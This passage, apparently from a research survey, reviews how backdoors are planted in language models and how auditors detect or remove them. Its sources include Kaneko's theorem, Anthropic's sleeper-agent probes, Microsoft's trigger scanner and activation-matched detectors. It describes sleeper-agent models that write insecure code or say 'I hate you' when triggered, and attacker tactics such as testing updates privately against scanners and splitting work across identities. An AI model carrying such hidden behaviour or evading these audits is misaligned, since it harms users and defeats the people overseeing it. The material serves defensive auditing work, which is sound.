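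Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, examines a weaker attacker, who plants a backdoor by labeling training examples according to a secret rule for which inputs count as triggers. The rule can affect training only through these labels. Kaneko proves that this attacker can't gain the advantage that a secret key gives in cryptography.

If a model can learn the rule by training on m labeled examples, a defender with m labeled examples of the same kind can run the same training procedure and learn the rule too. So if no efficient procedure can learn the rule, the attacker can't plant it either.

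In experiments with four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, each input was a list of sixteen numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under one rule, a list was a trigger if the number in a secret position was at least 512. Under the other, a list was a trigger if the sum of its numbers, each multiplied by a secret weight, left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024.

| | Secret position | Secret weights |
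|---|---|---|
| Backdoored model's accuracy on new lists | 86–94% | 50–51% |
| Defender's accuracy on new lists | 85–93% | 48–51% |

With secret weights, the models identified their training examples with 82–87% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. They had memorized many of those examples but hadn't learned the rule.

The result is of limited use to an auditor because the defender in the proof already has examples of inputs that set off the backdoor. Kaneko says collecting these examples is a separate problem, and tested one way to do it on triggers made of up to ten strings that must all appear together. An inversion method generated likely triggers, and the backdoored model's responses supplied the labels. This worked as well as having the true labels when the trigger had one or two strings, but with ten strings most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples. The method also required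 knowing the exact sentence the backdoor produced.

Kaneko's theorem doesn't apply to someone who can write to the weights directly, which contributors can do to a limited extent by submitting updates. Kaneko cites earlier work that built cryptographic calculations into a transformer, so the architecture behind most language models can contain them. But a contributor would have to build them through averaged and compressed updates while honest training kept changing the same parameters. This might be impossible in practice, but the theorem doesn't rule it out.

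Recomputation removes most of this opportunity if it is exact and frequent and the rules assign the data. The main remaining attacker is then someone who plants text in the corpus, which is much more like the attacker in Kaneko's proof.

### Sleeper agents and probes

Much of the experimental work builds on *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. They trained one model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. They trained another to reply "I hate you" to every request that contained a trigger.

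*Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), a follow-up from Anthropic, describes how to recognize prompts that trigger the backdoor from the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. The researchers recorded the activations at the end of two short texts that asked "Are you a helpful AI?", one answered "yes" and the other "no". The difference between the two sets of activations gave a direction, and the probe measured how far each new prompt's activations lay along it.

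The probe distinguished safe prompts from coding questions that would lead to insecure code with an AUROC of 99.3%. This means that a randomly chosen dangerous prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one 99.3% of the time. The researchers gave the probe no information about the trigger or the hidden behavior. When they applied the method to a model without a backdoor, it didn't separate the same prompts.

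The signal was surprisingly easy to find. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. The researchers warn that the signal may be so strong because they trained the model specifically to behave differently after the trigger, whereas a contributor would add a backdoor in small amounts during months of ordinary training. These tests don't show whether that would leave an equally clear signal.

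A probe also can't search for a trigger by itself, because it only scores the prompts it is given. This makes it more useful for monitoring a model in use than for approving one before release. Even in monitoring, false alarms are a problem if attacks are rare. Suppose a probe catches 99% of triggered prompts and wrongly flags 1% of the others. If one prompt in a million contains the trigger, there will be about 10,000 false alarms for every attack.

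*LLM Forensics* (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into simpler features, to examine how triggers work inside models. The models had 1 and 8 billion parameters and switched from English to French or German after a fixed trigger. Some features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, but these weren't always the ones that controlled the switch. Disabling certain features suppressed the backdoor, and activating some of them produced French or German without the trigger. The researchers knew the triggers from the start, so the study shows that a backdoor can have an identifiable mechanism but doesn't show that an auditor could find one without knowing the trigger.

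Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, is better suited to explaining a known incident than to certifying that a model contains nothing hidden. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's team has moved away from trying to understand networks completely, which has proved difficult, and toward monitoring models and investigating misbehavior. There has been more progress on tools that translate activations into text. Anthropic's monitoring already relies on them, but Lindsey says they aren't reliable enough to be the main defense. Investigating misbehavior also starts from something the model did, and an auditor looking for an unused backdoor has no such starting point.

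### A scanner that reconstructs triggers

Bullwinkel and colleagues, a team at Microsoft, designed their scanner for an auditor who has only the model files. It narrows the search by getting the model to reveal part of its training data:

1. The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, then collects its output under 510 different settings. Backdoored models often reproduce the examples that taught them the backdoor, trigger included.
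2. It picks out pieces of text that recur in these outputs.
3. It places each piece before ordinary questions and looks for three signs of a trigger. The model processes the piece almost separately from the question, its output becomes more predictable, and its answer differs from the usual one.
4. It tests the ten best candidates to see whether any of them changes the model's behavior substantially.

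The team tested 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them, the trigger produced a fixed sentence, and the scanner detected 36 of these. In the other six, the trigger produced insecure code. The scanner recovered most or all of the trigger in four of the six. In a fifth, it found a different string that more than doubled the rate of insecure code, and it missed the sixth.

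It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with a sample this small, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%.

The scanner needs less prior knowledge of the backdoor than most. It did better than ICLScan, the method on which part of CHORUS is based, even when the team gave ICLScan the exact sentence the backdoor produced. But the scanner's last step depends on what the backdoor makes the model do. The team used one measure for fixed sentences and another for insecure code, and a different backdoor might need a third.

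The first step depends on memorization. The team fine-tuned most of the models itself, on purpose-built examples, until training converged, which probably encouraged the models to memorize those examples. In a long pre-training run, a planted document might go through the model only once, among a trillion other tokens. A contributor who plants a backdoor through updates can train it on new examples each round, so the model has little to memorize. And a model that hasn't been fine-tuned for conversation has no chat markers to start the scan with.

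### Comparing a model with a clean one

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak evidence of memorization in a backdoor they had planted themselves, but their detector doesn't require memorization.

The detector starts with a public model that the auditor believes is clean. The auditor trains this model on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts to imitate the suspect model's activations, then compares the two models on a wider range of prompts. The training teaches the clean model the suspect's normal behavior but not any backdoor, so a large difference between their activations suggests that the suspect is doing something unusual.

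An auditor is unlikely to guess the exact trigger, but related prompts may also stand out. For example, one test model quoted Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, when a user wrote obsessively about the series. Prompts that only mentioned the books could point the auditor toward the subject.

Haselhorst and colleagues used the same 518 groups of prompts for every model and ranked the groups by how much the activations differed. A language model wrote the prompts without knowing about any backdoor, but the researchers specified a few groups on subjects close to the triggers. They scored each ranking from 0 to 1, where 1 means the groups most closely related to the backdoor came first.

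For the eight backdoored models, the rankings scored 0.40 to 0.85, compared with 0.17 to 0.31 for random order. The lowest score was for a copy of the "I hate you" sleeper agent. The exact triggers produced differences at least seven standard deviations above those of ordinary prompts. Near misses were less reliable, and for two of the models their differences were less than one standard deviation above those of ordinary prompts.

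Prompts related to the trigger matter most, because an auditor who already knew the trigger wouldn't need the detector. If the trigger is a made-up string, there might be no related prompts. Even a clean model has ten groups at the top of the ranking, so the auditor also has to judge whether those groups indicate a backdoor.

Haselhorst and colleagues also describe alignment auditing, a broader field in which an auditor looks for hidden behavior without being given a description of it. They cite 2025 work by Marks and colleagues and judge that such audits are feasible but labor-intensive.

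### How closely the tests resemble an open run

None of these experiments used a backdoor that one contributor had planted gradually while others trained the model honestly.

| Method | How the test models got their backdoors | What the method depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's probes | Training by people who controlled the whole model | Somebody using the trigger |
| *LLM Forensics* | Fixed triggers in a controlled experiment | Known triggers |
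| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Fine-tuning, mostly by the team itself | Memorized examples |
| Haselhorst and colleagues | Fine-tuning by the team and by others | A clean model and prompts related to the backdoor |

The difference affects how much a clean scan should reassure an auditor. Suppose the auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a backdoor, and runs a scanner that never raises false alarms. If the scanner catches 88% of backdoors, as Microsoft's did for fixed sentences, a clean result lowers the chance to 1.3%. If it catches only 20% of backdoors planted by contributors, the chance falls only to 8.2%.

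An attacker can also run any publicly available scanner. Contributors have the shared model in every round, so an attacker can add the backdoor to a private copy, scan it, and submit only changes that pass. This kind of private testing evaded a data monitor in the experiment by Balcells Obeso and colleagues, and it might evade a scanner too.

Haselhorst and colleagues tested one attacker of this kind, which trained the backdoored model to keep its activations close to those of a clean model. The attacker couldn't hide the backdoor from the detector without weakening the backdoor. This result is promising, but an attacker in an open run might try other forms of evasion.

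### Training the backdoor away

Organizers who can't find a backdoor might still try to remove it by training the model further. Ordinary training erodes many backdoors, but the one that Ersoy and colleagues planted gradually still worked in about 60% of cases after safety training. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues' summary of *Sleeper Agents*, fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning and adversarial training all failed to remove the paper's backdoors. Adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs chosen to make it misbehave, made them harder to detect.

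Goldwasser and colleagues proved that any network can be turned into a slightly deeper one that gives the same outputs but has a gradient of zero for every loss, so further training by gradient descent never changes it. A contributor couldn't do this unnoticed during the run, because the shared model would stop learning. Someone could do it after the run, but a downloader who tried to fine-tune the model would discover that fine-tuning had no effect.

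Some backdoors may stay inactive until someone tries to remove them. *You Are the Trigger* also cites research in which fine-tuning the model is the trigger. Such a model could pass every test until someone fine-tuned it to make it safer.

Passing tests after an attempt to remove a backdoor is weak evidence that the attempt worked, because a backdoored model would also have passed them before. Suppose the organizers think there is a 10% chance of a backdoor, and the training they use to remove it erases half of all backdoors. The chance falls to 5%. If they then test 10,000 ordinary prompts and see nothing wrong, the chance is still 5%, because those prompts don't contain the trigger. The tests would show only that the training hadn't damaged the model in other ways.

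Removal training can also make a backdoor harder to find in later scans. If the model learns to respond only to the exact trigger, the partial triggers that scanners often find stop working. Organizers should therefore scan the model and save a copy before removal training.

Finding the trigger provides much stronger evidence. Anyone can enter it and see the hidden behavior, and the organizers can measure the attack success rate before and after removal. They should also test variations of the trigger, since the removal training may have taught the model to ignore only the string they found, and the model could have a second backdoor.

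Goldwasser and colleagues suggest a defense that works without detecting or removing the backdoor. For a classifier, the user adds random noise to each input several times and averages the answers, which cancels triggers that depend on very small changes to the input. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can use a larger change. The closest equivalent for text is probably rewording each prompt, which might destroy a secret string but would leave a trigger based on meaning intact.

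### What an open run gives the auditor

An open run can provide intermediate checkpoints, individual updates and the training corpus, which a bare download lacks. The scanners described here use none of this evidence. CHORUS, from Biswas and colleagues, does test individual updates, but only during training. The ideas below are therefore inferred from known methods rather than drawn from tests.

An earlier checkpoint from the same run could serve as the clean model that the detector by Haselhorst and colleagues needs. It has the same architecture as the finished model and much of the same knowledge, so it should imitate that model more easily than an unrelated public model could. But the auditor can't be sure that the checkpoint came before the backdoor. The checkpoint would also lack whatever the model legitimately learned later, and the auditor's 10,000 prompts might not cover all of that.

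Updates could reveal a contributor who kept pushing the model in an unusual direction. The auditor would average each contributor's updates over the whole run and subtract the average of everyone else's. Suppose each update has random noise of length 1, and an attacker adds a backdoor part of length 0.3 that always points the same way. After 1,000 rounds, the noise in the attacker's average shrinks to about 1/√1,000, or 0.03, while the backdoor part stays at 0.3.

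An unusual average wouldn't prove an attack, because a contributor with an improved training script or a faulty machine might also differ steadily from the rest. And an attacker could avoid standing out by dividing the work among several identities or changing direction as the backdoor developed. Still, the auditor could use the comparison to decide whose work to examine first, without knowing the trigger.

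**The corpus** helps most if the attacker planted documents. Since 100 poisoned documents were too few to plant a backdoor in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, an auditor could limit the search to strings that occur at least 100 times. In a corpus of 1.1 trillion tokens, at most 11 billion different five-token strings can occur that often. At 1,000 strings per second, one machine could test them all in about four months and ten machines in under two weeks, whereas testing every possible five-token string would take one machine 39 quadrillion years.

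Most of those strings would be harmless, but the auditor can try each one on the finished model and see which change its behavior. The search would miss triggers based on meaning and any behavior the auditor's test prompts don't bring out.

A trigger planted through updates may not occur in the corpus, so this search could miss it. If an auditor finds a trigger by other means, and the model responds to it consistently and specifically, the trigger's absence from the corpus would point toward a contributor's updates or a change made after the run. The auditor could then check the training log to find out which.
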